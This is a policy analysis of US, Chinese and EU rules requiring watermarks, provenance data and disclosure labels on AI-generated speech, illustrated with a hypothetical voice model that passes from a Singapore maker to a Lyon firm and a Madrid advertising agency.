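California's SB 942 is the closest American counterpart to Article 50(2). It was due to take effect in January 2026, but a later law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August, the same day as Article 50. Synthesia (2026), a video company subject to both sets of rules, confirmed that date in late July.

SB 942 covers makers of generative systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure into synthetic audio, images and video. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. As far as technically feasible, it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Makers must also let users add a label that people can notice. Each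 violation can bring a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The law is hard to apply to openly licensed models. A covered provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Apache-2.0 and MIT contain no such condition. It is also unclear how to count the monthly users of a model that runs offline.

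AB 853 gives hosts a duty that Article 50 lacks. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the weights or source code of generative systems for download by Californians may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required disclosures. Much will depend on "knowingly", because a large host can't test every upload. It is open to argument whether the ban covers small makers' models, or weights released without a program. If it covers weights alone, only a built-in mark would clearly satisfy it.

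From the same date, large online platforms must check uploads for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new phones, cameras and voice recorders must let buyers embed this data in genuine recordings.

Federal law regulates the use of AI-generated voices in phone calls but not the voice models themselves. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, and recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. The ruling followed the fake Biden robocall, and the fine against Steven Kramer was for falsifying caller ID. Neither the ruling nor the fine requires makers of voice models to mark their output.

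Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, actual or simulated, against unauthorised commercial use. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. The distributor of a general text-to-speech model has a reasonable defence, since the model has many other uses. Someone who fine-tunes it to imitate one singer and uploads the result is much more exposed to liability, and the host may be too.

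The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance. It would target products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, and require platforms to remove such replicas after a valid notice. It has no legal force while it remains a bill. These likeness laws concern permission, so a watermark does not determine whether a clone is legal under them.

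### China's approach

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more of the responsibility. A service that synthesises or imitates a human voice must normally add an audible label at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. The accompanying national standard accepts a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The service must also record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic, who provided it and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

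China requires platforms to check the metadata of uploads for an AI label. If they find one, they must tell the audience that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, they must describe the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares it synthetic, and as suspected AI-generated when they only detect traces of synthesis. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act places no such duty on platforms that merely distribute a clip. The Chinese approach makes labels more visible, but metadata is easy to lose, and detectors can wrongly flag genuine speech as suspected AI-generated.

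A Chinese service may supply audio without the audible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The service must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a clip. But the measures address online services, so they give little assurance about speech that someone abroad generates with a local copy of Qwen3-TTS.

### A model that crosses borders

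Suppose a company in Singapore publishes the weights of a voice model in October 2026, together with a short script that adds an AudioSeal watermark. A public site hosts the files. A firm in Lyon fine-tunes the model, writes its own interface and sells the result as a voice service. An advertising agency in Madrid uses the service to make a radio advertisement in a footballer's voice, with his permission, and a station broadcasts it.

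| Party | Likely role under Article 50 | Duty | Useful evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker in Singapore | Model maker only | None, though the Commission encourages marking | The original script and any watermark tests |
| Hosting site | Neither provider nor deployer | None | The files and their upload dates |
| Firm in Lyon | Provider | Mark the speech and supply a detector | Original output, test records and the detector |
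| Agency in Madrid | Deployer | Tell listeners that the voice is artificial | The file it received and the finished advertisement |
| Radio station | Neither, if it only broadcasts | None, though the Commission encourages it to keep the marks | A recording of the broadcast |

The firm in Lyon has the marking duty. If a company modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and offers it under its own name, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new system. The same should hold for a company that builds a system around someone else's weights. If the firm's new interface leaves out the maker's script, every file is unmarked, and the firm can't shift responsibility to the maker in Singapore. The firm may rely on a watermark the maker built into the weights, but it remains responsible for the result and would need to retest the watermark because fine-tuning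 may have weakened it.

The law can apply to the maker wherever it is based. If it also ran its own voice website for European customers, it would be the provider of that service. If the agency had downloaded the weights and built its own system, it would probably have been both the provider and the deployer. The footballer's permission matters for his rights over his voice, but the agency still has to tell listeners that the voice is artificial.

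If a listener records the advertisement from the radio and the detector finds nothing, the listener can't tell why. The firm may never have marked the speech, or the broadcast and re-recording may have destroyed the marks, since the metadata would not survive and AudioSeal failed Wen and colleagues' re-recording test. A regulator could generate new samples from the service, but these would only show whether it marks speech now.

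The best evidence dates from before the broadcast. If the agency ran the detector when it received the file and kept the signed result, the hash would tie that result to the exact file. The firm could produce a similar record, but the agency's is more convincing because the firm has an interest in the outcome. If neither kept anything, the firm may have complied fully but be unable to prove it for this advertisement.

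### Whether marking duties reach the right people

Critics can object that these rules burden the wrong party. The firm in Lyon has to pay for signing certificates, watermark tests and a detector, while a fraudster can download the same weights and ignore the rules.

Supporters can reply that Article 50 also covers advertisers, publishers and others who might mislead people without committing fraud, and that most of them use ordinary services. The law also limits the burden by letting providers use other companies' marking tools and detectors, and by exempting people who use a voice model purely for themselves from the labelling duty.

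The reply is convincing for advertisements and online media, but the objection still holds for fraud, especially where EU rules don't require marking for model weights released on their own. California's rule for hosts may pressure makers to build watermarks into future models, but it can't change copies people have already downloaded.
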